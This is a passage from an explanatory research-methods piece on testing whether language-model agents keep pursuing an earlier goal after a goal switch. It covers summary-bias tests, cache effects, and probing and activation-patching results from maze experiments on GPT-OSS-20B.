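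Some agents summarize their history when it gets too long, so summaries are worth testing separately. A summary written during the A phase will naturally keep what matters for A. In the flight example, it might list ten Lisbon fares but omit the user's travel dates, which the agent also needs for Porto. The tester can have the same writer summarize one history twice, once for a reader who will continue A and once for a reader who will do B, including the same facts about the environment in both. If agents given B still pursue A more often after reading the first summary, its emphasis is probably the cause. This test is the text version of transplanting memories formed under A and under B.

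Caching could invalidate all of these controls. To save time, many systems store the numbers that the model computed for earlier parts of the text. Those numbers depend on all the text before them, so the stored numbers for a trade in step 10 may still reflect an instruction that the tester has since deleted. The tester has to discard the cache and make the model process the edited text from the beginning.

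An expert working towards B can show whether a leftover Lisbon search is useful for that goal. Another check is to remove the agent's earlier search results. If the agent then takes longer to complete B, it was using them.

### Decoding a goal and a plan from the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, as it moved through mazes. The model received the whole maze as a grid of characters, with A marking the agent's position and G marking the goal, and chose one move at a time.

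They took the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it began reasoning, and trained probes to predict what was in each square. A small neural network identified about 70% of squares correctly, while a linear probe stayed below 40%. The probe often marked several squares around the goal as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps from the right place, even on the largest grids, which were 15 by 15 squares.

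Another decoder predicted the agent's next moves from the model's activity. It got the first move right 66% of the time using activity recorded just after reasoning, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. Longer plans were harder to recover, with the first five moves predicted correctly in about 7% of cases before reasoning, against 0.1% by chance. Accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after, perhaps because by then the model was mainly representing its next move.

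The goal stayed in one place throughout each run, so the study doesn't test switching. Its standard prompt also contained only the current grid and no earlier moves. If an experimenter had moved the goal partway through a run, the agent would have had no record of the old position. A switch test would have to keep the earlier grids and moves in the prompt.

Because the old grid is still in the text, a probe could probably still find the old goal's position after the agent had turned toward the new one, as with the averager. The decoder for planned moves would be more informative. If it predicts a path to the old goal immediately after the switch and a path to the new one two steps later, the plan has changed, even though the probe may still find the old position.

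The decoded map can also help explain a failure. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were wrong for the real maze were right for the map decoded from the model. After a switch, an agent that heads for the wrong square may therefore be aiming at the new goal but have misjudged its position. The comparison needs a control, because imprecise maps will make some wrong moves look right by chance.

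The researchers found the goal harder to edit than to read. They took the network's activity from a run in which they had moved either the agent or the goal, and inserted it into the original run. Replacing the activity in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in every layer they could edit always changed the move, as long as they did so in the part of the text that described the grid or just before the model answered. The information that guides the agent therefore seems to be spread across layers, so a decoded first goal could still influence the agent even if editing one layer had no effect.

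Their mazes with keys show why the control in which the agent is given B from the start matters here too. When the experimenters added a key that opened nothing, the agent still collected it in 17% of runs, although nobody had asked it to, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. If a tester used "fetch the key" as A and then switched to another goal, some agents would go for the key regardless of the earlier instruction.
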